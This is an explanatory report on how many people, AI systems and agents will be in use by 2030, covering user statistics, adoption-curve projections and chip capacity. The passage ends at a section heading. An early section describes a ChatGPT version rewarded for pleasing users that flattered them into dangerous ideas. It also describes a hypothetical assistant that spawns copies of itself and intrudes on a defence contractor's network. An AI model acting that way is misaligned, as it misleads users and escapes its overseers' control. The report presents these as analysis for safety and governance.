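# How many AI systems people will use by 2030, and why the scale of deployment matters for safety and governance

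## What counts as an AI system in use

The scale of AI deployment is how many people and organisations use AI, how many systems are running, and how many tasks they are used for. AI companies forecast it to decide how many data centres to build, and economists want forecasts so they can estimate what will happen to work. Researchers in AI safety and governance study how AI systems go wrong and which rules might help. Scale matters to them because a fault too rare to appear in testing can turn up every day once a billion people use the product, and because a system on which much of an economy relies is hard to switch off.

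Forecasts for 2030 disagree widely, partly because forecasters count different things. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 AI agents (roughly, programs that carry out tasks on their own) and mentions another public list of more than 600. *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure* (2025) gives a forecast of 2 to 5 trillion agents by 2036. Better data would not reconcile these numbers, because the Index covers prominent products that anyone can buy or download, while the forecast includes every chatbot, every piece of software that runs a model, and every microservice (a small program that does one job inside a larger one).

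### Models, training and inference

A model is a trained neural network, stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which a computer adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text until the model predicts the next piece of text well. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes two later stages that use rewards. One rewards answers that follow instructions and the developer's guidelines, and the other rewards correct solutions to problems a computer can check, such as mathematics and code.

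Inference is running a trained model to produce output. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word answer takes about 400 tokens. A developer trains each version of a model essentially once, then runs inference every time someone uses it. Nearly all of what follows concerns inference.

An alignment failure occurs when a system acts against its developers' or users' intentions because of aims or habits it learned in training. Arbel and colleagues compare the model to a puppy scolded for urinating in the living room, which may learn only to avoid that room and urinate in the bedroom instead. Their real example is a version of ChatGPT that was rewarded for pleasing its users and became so flattering that it encouraged dangerous ideas. By contrast, a wrong date is an ordinary mistake, and a phishing email written at a fraudster's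 request is misuse. These categories are hard to tell apart in practice because a bad output often looks the same whatever caused it.

### One model, many instances

A hypothetical company trains one model and sells it in three ways. Its chatbot serves 10 million people a day, who open two conversations each. Its coding tool serves 200,000 programmers, who start five sessions each. A software firm rents the model to build a customer-service agent, which 4,000 shops, banks and airlines set up with their own instructions, refund rules and access to order records. Each business's agent handles 500 conversations a day.

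That deployment can be counted as one model, three products, about 4,000 configured agents or 23 million instances a day. Each product is an AI system, meaning a model (sometimes several) together with its instructions, tools and interface. An instance is one running session of a model that serves one user or one task. All 23 million instances run on the same weights. A programmer who fixes a bug, asks the chatbot for a recipe and argues with an airline about a refund would say she had used three AI systems, while the model-maker would count one.

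In the real market, Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. The number of configured agents is a poor guide to how widely they are used, because some reach far more people than others. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), builders gave user numbers for 35 deployments, of which 15 had users in the hundreds and 9 had between tens of thousands and over a million a day.

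Counting machines doesn't give the number of AI instances, because one conversation can run across several pieces of hardware and one chip can process several conversations in parallel (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026). The number per chip varies widely. In benchmark results that Wccftech reported, Nvidia's GB300 sustained about 57 agents per chip and its older H200 only 1.4. One conversation can also involve several models, since a chatbot may route an easy question to a fast model and the next, harder one to a slower model. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users are talking to a virtual entity bound to the conversation's memory, rather than to a model or a machine. Counting these entities is close to how a user would count, with one AI per conversation.

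Researchers who model populations of AIs define the unit to suit their equations. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) counts active systems, not machines, processes or individual requests, so a copy of a model's weights doesn't count until it is running and able to help add more systems. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) defines an instance as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. If a company switched to a model that needs eight times the computing power and served the same conversations, its AI population would stay the same under the first definition and rise eightfold under the second.

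### What makes an instance an agent

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service, with little human direction between steps. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent more loosely as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Staufer and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an agent must work with limited oversight, reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, change something in the world beyond the conversation, and handle more than one narrow kind of job. They also required systems to be publicly available and show some sign of impact, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least a billion dollars. Of the 95 candidates found in a search, 30 met these criteria.

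Agents that start other agents make counting even harder. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The user accepts, and the assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and brings in a cluster of small open-source agents. One of these programs uses a defence contractor's network, which brings the FBI to the user's door. The original and its copies could count as one agent or eighteen. For legal purposes, Arbel and colleagues would count copies that pursue the same goals as one agent, because penalising one copy deters nothing if another is free to reach the shared goal. An engineer working out how many chips the job needs would count eighteen, and a market researcher would count one customer.

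### Stocks, flows and concurrency

A stock is how many agents exist because someone has set them up. A flow is how much happens in a period: conversations a day, tokens a week. Concurrency is how many are running at the same moment. A simple rule from queueing theory connects flow and concurrency:

average number running = number started per minute × average minutes each one runs

Applied to the invented company, with made-up but plausible running times, it gives this:

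| Product | Configured agents | Instances per day | Running time of each | Running at once, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1 | 20 million | 1 minute | 13,900 |
| Coding tool | 1 | 1 million | 30 minutes | 20,800 |
| Customer service | 4,000 | 2 million | 3 minutes | 4,200 |

So 23 million instances a day mean about 39,000 are running at any moment. The coding tool starts only 4% of the instances but accounts for more than half of those running. The customer-service agents account for about a tenth of those running, although they make up nearly the entire stock.

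The same arithmetic turns real usage figures into much smaller numbers running at once. People sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*. If we assume, for illustration, that each answer took ten seconds, an average of about 290,000 answers were in progress at once. Derek Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) assumes that an AI "virtual friend" would be active for six hours a week. That is one hour in 28, so a million virtual friends would mean about 36,000 running at once. The peaks would be higher than these averages because demand is concentrated in waking and working hours.

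Longer tasks, by contrast, increase the number of sessions running at once. Anthropic found that the median stretch of work in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasts about 45 seconds before the agent stops. The longest stretches (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If one session in a hundred ran for eight hours and the rest for 45 seconds, the long ones would make up nearly nine tenths of the sessions running at a given moment. Concurrency could therefore rise steeply by 2030, even without new users, if people hand over longer jobs.

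Even "running" needs a definition, because an agent occupies an AI chip for only part of its session. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* describes sessions as alternating between requests to the model, tool use and waiting. A later study by Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours per user per week, or 12% of the week, but the model is not computing for all 20 hours. The testing firm Artificial Analysis handles this by replaying recorded coding sessions on a system and finding the largest number of agents it can serve at once at an acceptable speed. That number is a limit on capacity and doesn't measure how many agents people have actually started.

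A count of the AI systems people have set up can mislead, because many of them sit idle. OODA Loop's *Agentic AI workforce is more than doubling year on year, says Salesforce* reports the business-software company's finding that customers more than doubled their agents in a year. That could mean twice the work, or the same work divided among more agents. Shiller leaves unused systems out of his estimates, and gives the example of someone who tries ten AI personas before settling on one as a therapist.

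Flows look safer, but the choice of unit can skew them too. Anthropic cannot reliably link the separate requests that customers' software sends to its models into sessions, so it sampled about a million individual tool calls. Nearly half were for software engineering. A programming task takes many small steps, and Anthropic cautions that such a sample overrepresents this kind of work, so software engineering's share of tool calls should not be read as its share of agents.

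### People, and the AI they did not choose

The usual measure of how many people use an AI service is weekly active users, the accounts or people that used it at least once in a week. Laws that apply above a certain number of users have their own definitions. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that one person with several accounts or devices can appear more than once in such a total, including the 1.2 billion a week that OpenAI reports for ChatGPT. Adding services together makes the double counting worse. Search Engine Land's *Nearly all ChatGPT users still rely on Google* reported from web-traffic data that 95.3% of ChatGPT's users also visited Google in August 2025.

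Those figures mostly cover chosen use, in which someone knowingly opens a chatbot. In embedded use, the AI is part of something the person was using anyway, such as a search engine that puts a generated summary above its links, a phone that rewrites a message or sorts photographs, or a car that brakes for a pedestrian. The Pew Research Center found that 18% of the Google searches it studied in March 2025 produced an AI summary, according to Fortune (2025). If that share held across all of Google's roughly 14 billion daily searches, which is far from certain, Google would show about 2.5 billion summaries a day, as many as the daily prompts to ChatGPT a few months later. Peec AI, a company that sells analysis of AI search, estimates that the summaries reach 2.5 billion people a month.

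Embedded use should probably count as using AI when the concern is influence on people. Pew found that just over a quarter of searches with an AI summary ended without a click on any link, against 16% of those without one. This suggests, but does not prove, that many people took the summary as their answer. Surveys will tend to miss such use because people cannot report what they have not noticed. They will also tend to miss people who unknowingly deal with another party's AI agent. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their Index do not, by default, disclose that they are AI to users or third parties.

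### Use inside AI companies

Counting only systems that customers or the general public can reach leaves out those that AI companies run for themselves. These companies divide their chips between research, training and inference for customers, and a growing part of the research involves agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices an outside customer would pay, had recently been doubling about every month. This use barely affects user totals because there are so few researchers, and the AI Agent Index deliberately covers only products open to the public. Yet these agents work on the next generation of models, close to the weights and the training code, where an alignment failure could be unusually damaging.

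### Matching the unit to the question

Social reach is the number of people AI can persuade, inform or make dependent on it. The unit is people, including those who use AI embedded in other products. This measure is crude because it gives the same weight to someone who asks for one recipe a week and someone who confides in a chatbot every night.

Questions about labour require a count of the agents running at the same time. An employer can compare that number with the number of staff at work, after adjusting for software being faster than people and not sleeping. The same count is needed for loss of control, where AI systems act in ways that people can no longer correct or stop, because what matters is how many agents could act before anyone intervened. It should include agents running inside the companies that built them, but not agents that were set up and never started, which pose no such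 problem today.

The number of failures is the number of interactions, or of actions in the case of agents, multiplied by the rate at which they go wrong. The number of different underlying models determines whether those failures are scattered or happen all at once. The invented company has 23 million chances a day for something to go wrong and about 39,000 instances running at any moment. Because all the instances share one set of weights, a flaw in those weights would be present in every instance.

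## How many people use AI, and projections to 2030

By early December 2026, ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had about 1.2 billion weekly users. Nobody publishes a worldwide count of people who use any AI, so the two best-known forecasts for 2030 predict only the number of ChatGPT users. Estimating the worldwide total requires combining company announcements, commercial data on app use, and surveys that mostly cover the United States.

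### What the companies report

ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022 and had 100 million weekly users within a year, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers* put the total at 200 million in August 2024, double the year before, and Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Prompts Climbs to 2.5 Billion Daily Prompts* put it at 300 million that December. It rose from 500 million at the end of March 2025 to 700 million in August and 800 million in October, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*.

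The next figure, more than 900 million, comes from OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), a 27 February statement that mainly announced $110 billion of new investment. The date of the first billion depends on how users are counted. On 31 July OpenAI announced more than a billion "active users". According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), that count covered all of OpenAI's products, including its coding tool, and the company didn't say whether it meant weekly or monthly users. The News in Data dates the first billion weekly users to August. By 8 September OpenAI was reporting more than a billion weekly users across its products (Friar, *The Work Now Within Reach*, 2026).

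Growth since then is unclear. Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, told the newsletter Big Technology on 2 November that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in 60 days, or about 100 million a month (relayed in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, 2026). But OpenAI had already given the 1.2 billion figure on 29 September, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). In early December it was still saying "over 1.2 billion", according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Either growth nearly stopped after a very fast September, or the company rounds heavily and updates rarely. The second seems more likely, but the public figures aren't enough to determine which is true.

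The News in Data sets the rivals side by side:

| Service | Users | Period | Who counted | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.1 billion | month | Sensor Tower | May 2026 |
| Gemini | 1 billion | month | Google | about August 2026 |
| Gemini | 662 million | month | Sensor Tower | May 2026 |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | month | Meta | May 2025 |
| Claude | 245 million | month | Sensor Tower | May 2026 |
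| Grok | 117 million | month | SpaceX | March 2026 |

Sensor Tower, which sells app data, uses the same method for every service. Its estimate for Gemini, Google's assistant, was about a quarter below the 900 million users that Google announced the same month. Anthropic publishes no total for Claude, which seems to be growing fastest, from a small base. Similarweb, another data seller, estimates that Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million to 157 million monthly users in the year to August 2026.

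In China, the research firm QuestMobile put ByteDance's Doubao at 172 million monthly users and DeepSeek at 145 million in September 2025. Both figures are over a year old and probably too low by now.

### Why the totals cannot be added

The latest user figures for the five Western services add up to about 3.6 billion, more than two-fifths of the world's population. That total is almost certainly higher than the number of people who use them, mainly because many people use several services.

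Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 American adults in March, on behalf of the research group Epoch AI, which AI services they had used in the past week. Of these adults, 31% had used ChatGPT, 21% Gemini, 11% Microsoft's Copilot and 8% Meta AI. The shares for all services add up to 85%, but only about half of the adults had used any, so the average user had used 1.7 services. Users report more services when the question has no time limit. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 49% of adults use chatbots, and the shares who ever use each of seven chatbots add up to 116%, or about 2.4 chatbots per user.

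Weekly and monthly totals can't be compared directly either. Someone who opens Gemini once a month counts in Google's monthly total but would appear in only one of four weekly counts. Such people are probably common, since Ipsos found that a third of people who had used AI in the past week had done so on only one day.

US figures allow a rough check on how much duplicate accounts inflate the totals. Americans sent about 13% of ChatGPT's prompts in mid-2025, according to Outlook Business. If they also made up 13% of its weekly users, the 900 million users in February 2026 would include about 119 million Americans. Ipsos' figure from a few days later, 31% of adults, equals about 84 million people. Teenagers account for some of the gap, and Americans may send more prompts each than other users do, but duplicate accounts would also push the first estimate above the second.

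Dividing 3.6 billion by 1.7 services per user gives about 2.1 billion people outside China. This is probably still too high, because it doesn't correct for duplicate accounts, and Meta's total includes people who use its assistant only inside WhatsApp or Instagram. The low end is ChatGPT's own 1.2 billion, or a little less. So probably between 1.2 and 2.1 billion people outside China use an AI assistant in a given month.

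The official China Internet Network Information Center, which surveys the population, counted 515 million generative AI users in China in June 2025, about twice as many as six months earlier. That adds at least half a billion people to the world total.

### What surveys find

Surveys count people, so they avoid the problem of duplicate accounts, but their results differ by more than their margins of error. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found that half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, and Ipsos' March poll found about the same share for the past week. Two months later, Edison Research at SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) put weekly use at 65%. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that researchers at Elon University also got 65% in May, up from 52% in early 2025.

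Some of this is real growth. Edison has run the same survey throughout the year, and PPC Land reports that between February and May the share using ChatGPT in the past week rose from 36% to 43%, while Gemini's share rose from 25% to 38%. But growth can't be the whole explanation, because Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* found that only 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August. That survey excludes people over 64, who use AI least, and also counts people who hadn't used it in the past week, so its figure should have been higher than the May results.

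The most likely explanation for the differences between polls is what people take "using AI" to mean. Among people who told Ipsos they had used Gemini, 47% had seen an AI summary above ordinary Google results, while only 39% had gone to Gemini itself and typed a question. Among those who said they had used Meta AI, 55% had used the version built into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger, and 21% had gone to its own site or app. A poll that names Google and Meta products will therefore count a lot of use of AI built into other products, which a poll about "chatbots" might miss.

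Changes in wording make trends harder to follow as well. Until 2026 Pew had asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, as a footnote in Pew Research Center (2026) explains, so its newest figure isn't strictly comparable with its older ones. Epoch AI reworded its questions in October 2026, when it began a monthly poll. According to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the top answer for frequency is now "5 or more days" a week, where earlier polls had "6-7 days". (The poll also lists an invented AI service, and Ipsos throws out anyone who claims to have used it.)

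How often people use AI is even less certain than how many do. Pew found that 24% of adults used chatbots at least daily in February. A few weeks later, Ipsos found that 16% of the past week's users, or 8% of all adults, had used AI on six or seven days. People probably round up when they describe a habit ("about once a day"), but have to count when asked about last week. Epoch AI's polls show fast growth on the stricter question. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. The total number of users grew much more slowly over the same months, so people who already used AI were using it more often. Friar reports a similar pattern in OpenAI's own data, where people on individual ChatGPT plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than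 in their first month.

Use differs more by age than by anything else these surveys measure. Pew found that 61% of Americans under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. But use among the young may be levelling off. *No, everyone is not using AI for everything* (yegg, 2026) quotes Gallup's surveys of Americans in Generation Z, in which the share who never use AI was 21% in 2025 and 19% in 2026. (yegg is Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, who has a business reason to doubt that everyone wants AI.) About a fifth of the keenest generation still never use AI after four years, which suggests that the ceiling is well below 100%, even in a rich country.

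### The logistic curve

New technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new people to reach. The simplest formula with this shape is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

N(t) is the number of users at time t, and K is the ceiling that number approaches but never reaches. The midpoint, t0, is the date when N reaches half of K and users are being added fastest. The rate r sets how steep the curve is. While N is far below K, the number of users multiplies by e^r each year, so an r of 0.65 means it nearly doubles. As N grows, the yearly growth rate falls in proportion to the share of K not yet reached, so at the midpoint it is half of r.

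Fitting the curve is easier after some rearranging:

ln(N / (K − N)) = r(t − t0)

The left side compares the people who have joined with those who haven't yet, and it rises in a straight line. If we assume a value for K, two observations determine r and t0.

If K is 3 billion, ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users on 27 February 2026 give a ratio of 0.9 to 2.1, whose logarithm is −0.847. Its 1.2 billion on 2 November give a ratio of 1.2 to 1.8, whose logarithm is −0.405. The logarithm rose by 0.442 in 0.68 years, so r is 0.65. At that rate, it would rise another 2.71 in the 4.16 years from 2 November 2026 to the end of 2030, reaching 2.30. The ratio would then be 10 to 1, so ChatGPT would have ten-elevenths of 3 billion, or about 2.7 billion weekly users.

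The same steps with other ceilings give:

| Assumed ceiling K | Rate r | Midpoint t0 | Weekly users, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.89 | May 2026 | 2.0 billion |
| 3 billion | 0.65 | June 2027 | 2.7 billion |
| 4 billion | 0.57 | April 2028 | 3.3 billion |
| 5 billion | 0.54 | December 2028 | 3.7 billion |

All four curves pass exactly through both observations, and between those points they are never more than about 10 million users apart. No announcement from OpenAI is precise enough to distinguish the curves, so the result for 2030 depends mostly on the assumed ceiling. Another year of data would help a little, since by November 2027 the curves range from about 1.57 billion to 1.75 billion users.

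Even with the ceiling K fixed, the projection depends on how we date the announcements. OpenAI gave roughly the same figure, 1.2 billion, in late September, early November and early December. With a ceiling of 5 billion, using the September date gives 4.1 billion users at the end of 2030, and using the December date gives 3.4 billion. With a ceiling of 3 billion, the projections are closer, at 2.8 and 2.6 billion, because the lower ceiling limits both.

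Could the data choose K for themselves? Three observations a, b and c at equal intervals determine the whole curve, including its ceiling:

K = (b²(a + c) − 2abc) / (b² − ac)

ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users in August 2024, 700 million in August 2025 and 1 billion in August 2026. From these figures, the formula gives a ceiling of 1.06 billion, which ChatGPT passed the next month. The December figures were 300 million in 2024, about 840 million in 2025 (interpolated between the October and February announcements) and 1.2 billion in 2026, and they give a ceiling of 1.3 billion. The same calculation in spring 2025, using the figures for August 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 (200, 300 and 500 million), would have given a negative ceiling, because growth was then roughly exponential and an exponential curve has no ceiling.

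The fitted ceiling went from nonexistent to 1.06 billion to 1.3 billion in under two years. Because the estimate changes with each new announcement, it deserves little weight. A low ceiling is still possible, and the longer series, taken at face value, looks more like that of a product that is flattening out than one on its way to 5 billion.

### The Bass model

The logistic curve leaves out how people come to adopt something. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, proposed a model in 1969 that separates people who adopt independently from those who copy others:

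new users per year = (p + q × N/K) × (K − N)

The last bracket is the number of people who haven't joined yet. Each year a fraction p of them join without being influenced by other users, for example after seeing an advertisement or a news story. A further fraction join because other people have, and this fraction rises toward q as N approaches K. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve with r equal to q.

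In a 1990 review of 213 applications of the model, Sultan, Farley and Lehmann found average values of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With ChatGPT at 1.2 billion users and an assumed ceiling of 3 billion, 1.8 billion people have yet to join. At the average values, 3% of them (54 million) would join independently in a year and about 15% (274 million) would join by imitation, for a total of about 330 million new users. Between February and November 2026, ChatGPT actually gained users at a rate of about 440 million a year, so it is spreading faster than the typical product in the review.

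This average case gives 2.4 billion users at the end of 2030 with a ceiling of 3 billion, and 3.4 billion with a ceiling of 5 billion. Both figures are about 300 million below the logistic results, so the choice of ceiling, which changes the projection by 1 billion, again matters far more than the choice of model.

The Bass model does help explain why some services grow so differently. Meta AI reached a billion monthly users in 20 months, less than half the time ChatGPT took to reach a billion weekly users, because Meta put it inside apps that billions of people already had. In the model, this corresponds to a very large p, the rate at which people adopt a product without being influenced by existing users. This kind of distribution can bring in many users quickly, but it is little evidence of whether they will stay.

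Both models have a weakness here because weekly users can leave. Bass wanted to predict first purchases of products such as refrigerators, and a first purchase can't be undone. Weekly users can also switch to a rival, so ChatGPT's ceiling could fall while the total number of AI users keeps rising. ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to data from the analytics firm Apptopia reported by Fortune (2026). ChatGPT still gained hundreds of millions of users over the same period.

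### What sets the ceiling

Forecasters can't get K from the data, so they have to estimate it from the number of people who could use the service. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 6 billion people were online in 2025 and 2.2 billion were not. About 1.1 billion of those online were in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT and the government approves only domestic services, which leaves 4.9 billion. More people will come online by 2030, which raises the number, but OpenAI requires users to be at least 13, which lowers it. About 5 billion is a reasonable round figure for the number of people who will be able to use ChatGPT in 2030.

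A ceiling of 5 billion therefore means that practically all of them use ChatGPT every week. Even in the United States, a rich, English-speaking country where OpenAI is based, Edison put ChatGPT's share at only 43% of adults in May 2026. At that rate, 5 billion people would yield about 2.2 billion weekly users. American use is still rising, so this benchmark is not a limit. But a K of 3 billion requires the rest of the connected world to use ChatGPT at a higher rate than Americans did in mid-2026.

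Price limits the number of users less than it might seem. Most people pay nothing for ChatGPT, and Friar describes free access, supported by advertising, as the way OpenAI brings in new users. Free access is also getting cheaper to provide, because the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, according to research that Stewart (2026) summarises in *The Epoch Brief*. A company could use those savings to offer free service in countries where advertisers pay little per person, or to build more capable models for people who pay. Only the free service would do much to raise K. Phones and mobile data still cost money, and for someone on a very low income these costs may matter more than the price of the chatbot.

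Language barriers are harder to judge. Models learn from written text, and many languages spoken by millions of people have little of it online, so models give worse answers in those languages. Services built around typing are also harder to use for people who struggle to read. Speech could avoid some of these problems. Fry said that 250 million people a week already talk to ChatGPT or dictate to it, about a fifth of its users, though he didn't say where they live.

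Unlike the other limits, national bans can start or end overnight. China's, by far the largest, removes over a billion people from ChatGPT's potential audience but hardly any from AI's, because Doubao, DeepSeek and others serve the same people. A large country that blocked foreign chatbots without having a good one of its own would reduce both audiences.

### Published projections for 2030

In November 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to have 2.6 billion weekly users by 2030, and about 8.5% of them, or 220 million, to pay. The same month, HSBC, the British bank, assumed about 3 billion users by 2030, or 44% of the world's adults.

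Both forecasts fall in the range that the curves give for a ceiling of 3 to 4 billion, but a straight line gives similar numbers. ChatGPT went from 800 million users in October 2025 to 1.2 billion in December 2026, and a line through those two points reaches 2.6 billion at the end of 2030. A line through the February and November 2026 figures reaches about 3 billion. So each forecast amounts to assuming that ChatGPT will keep adding roughly as many users a year as it does now for four more years. On an S-curve, that can happen only if the midpoint is still ahead or has just been reached.

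The share of ChatGPT users who pay is already close to the forecast for 2030. In early December OpenAI said that more than 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, roughly one in twelve weekly users. But this total includes business plans, whereas the 50 million that OpenAI reported in February covered only consumers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Depending on how the internal forecast treated business customers, OpenAI may be further behind the forecast than it appears from the percentages.

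OpenAI has an interest in a high number because it raises money from investors who value it partly on its future audience, and Fortune reported in February that it was planning to sell shares to the public. The company made the forecast for internal use, which makes it somewhat more believable than a press release, but internal targets can be optimistic too. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and got there seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

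HSBC sells research and banking services to investors and companies, so it profits from interest in AI shares. It had less reason to favor OpenAI in particular, and it estimated that even with 3 billion users, OpenAI would need another $207 billion of funding by 2030. But the user figure was an input to HSBC's financial model, and it seems to have received much less scrutiny than the funding shortfall that made the headlines.

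OpenAI's forecast would mean that 52% of the 5 billion eligible people use ChatGPT weekly, and HSBC's would mean 60%. Both figures are well above the American share of 43%. The forecasts are possible if American use keeps climbing and poorer countries follow quickly, but about 2 to 2.5 billion weekly users looks more likely, given competition from Gemini and Meta AI.

The same method gives a larger number for AI of every kind. Edison found that 65% of American adults used some AI service each week in May 2026. If the same share of the 5 billion people ChatGPT could reach and the 1.1 billion people online in China did so in 2030, about 4 billion people would use AI every week. This assumes the rest of the world will reach the American rate within four years, which is a guess. The 65% also includes people who only read an AI summary at the top of a search page.

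## How many AI agents the world's chips could run

Researchers estimate how many AI agents could run at once from the number of AI chips. They use this method because nobody publishes the number of agents running at a given moment. Surveys of users can't supply it either, because one person may have dozens of agents at work while another has none. An agent needs part of a chip whenever its model is producing output, so the number of chips limits the number of agents. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run between 30 million and 1.9 billion agents at once, depending mostly on which model the agents use.

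### The calculation

The method multiplies four numbers:

agents running at once = chips × share used for inference × agents per chip × utilisation

Manufacturing limits the number of chips. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, Dean (2025) judged that factories could make enough processors through 2027, but that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would be in short supply. Advanced packaging joins processors to memory. High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data quickly.

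Companies also need chips to train models and run experiments, so only some are left for inference. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that about 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to running models. The share available for agents worldwide is probably lower, because many AI chips do unrelated work. Dean assumed that Google and Meta used only about 30% of their AI chips to develop advanced AI, and most of the rest for systems that recommend videos, posts and advertisements.

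Utilisation is the fraction of that capacity in use. A company that buys enough chips to meet demand on a Tuesday afternoon will have idle ones on Sunday night. Prices and quotas can even out demand a little. For example, Anthropic has reduced quotas at peak hours and offered incentives for off-peak use, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

### What one chip can serve

The number of agents per chip is the hardest of the four to estimate. Epoch AI made an estimate for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, running on Nvidia's GB200 chips in racks of 72.

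A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole input at once and stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's weights and the user's cache from memory. Processor speed limits prefill, while decoding is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move from memory to the processor.

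Kimi's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes at least 0.87 milliseconds. One reading can serve every user in a batch, so it takes the same time for one user as for hundreds. With 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request, the rack's total output rises until the batch reaches about 870 users. Beyond that, the processors are the bottleneck, and adding users slows everyone down without raising total output. But each user is still getting hundreds of tokens a second, so the operator can keep adding users until each gets the slowest speed they will accept.

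Long contexts reduce the benefit of serving many users at once. Each user has a separate cache that grows with every token of the conversation, and the chips must read each cache separately. Prefill also takes more computation, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. With 25,000 tokens of input, a rack's output stops rising at about 130 users instead of 870.

Agents tend to have long contexts because they carry along files, tool results and their own earlier steps. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and humans for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, and that the agents were mostly rereading earlier text. Caching this text between steps saves the chips from processing it again, but it takes up memory, which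 is already scarce.

Epoch AI assumed that users expect at least 35 tokens a second, or about 26 words. Dividing its estimates of total output by 35 gives the number of sessions that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could have served at once:

| Input and output per request | Total output per second | Sessions at once | Sessions per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens | 570 million | 170 |
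| 25,000 and 1,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 tokens | 500 million tokens | 14 million | 4 |

Changing the context length alone changes the number of agents fortyfold. The number also falls in proportion to the speed at which each agent runs, so requiring 70 tokens a second would halve every figure in the last two columns. The figures for long requests are probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI treated each request as new, whereas an agent can reuse most of its cache from one step to the next.

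These output estimates already account for chips running below their rated performance. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 real test runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, which cut a rack's expected output by more than a third. The formulas also include a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, which raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

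Measuring agents directly avoids most of this theory. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports results from the company's replayed coding sessions. Forkast says the required speeds ranged from 20 to 180 tokens a second per agent. The figures of about 57 agents on a GB300 and 1.4 on an H200 come from this test. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 61,400 agents per megawatt on the GB300 and 2,600 on the H200. Nvidia helped develop the benchmark, so its lead is unsurprising. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Nvidia. That model is much cheaper to serve than the best American ones.

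### Epoch AI's estimate for 2027

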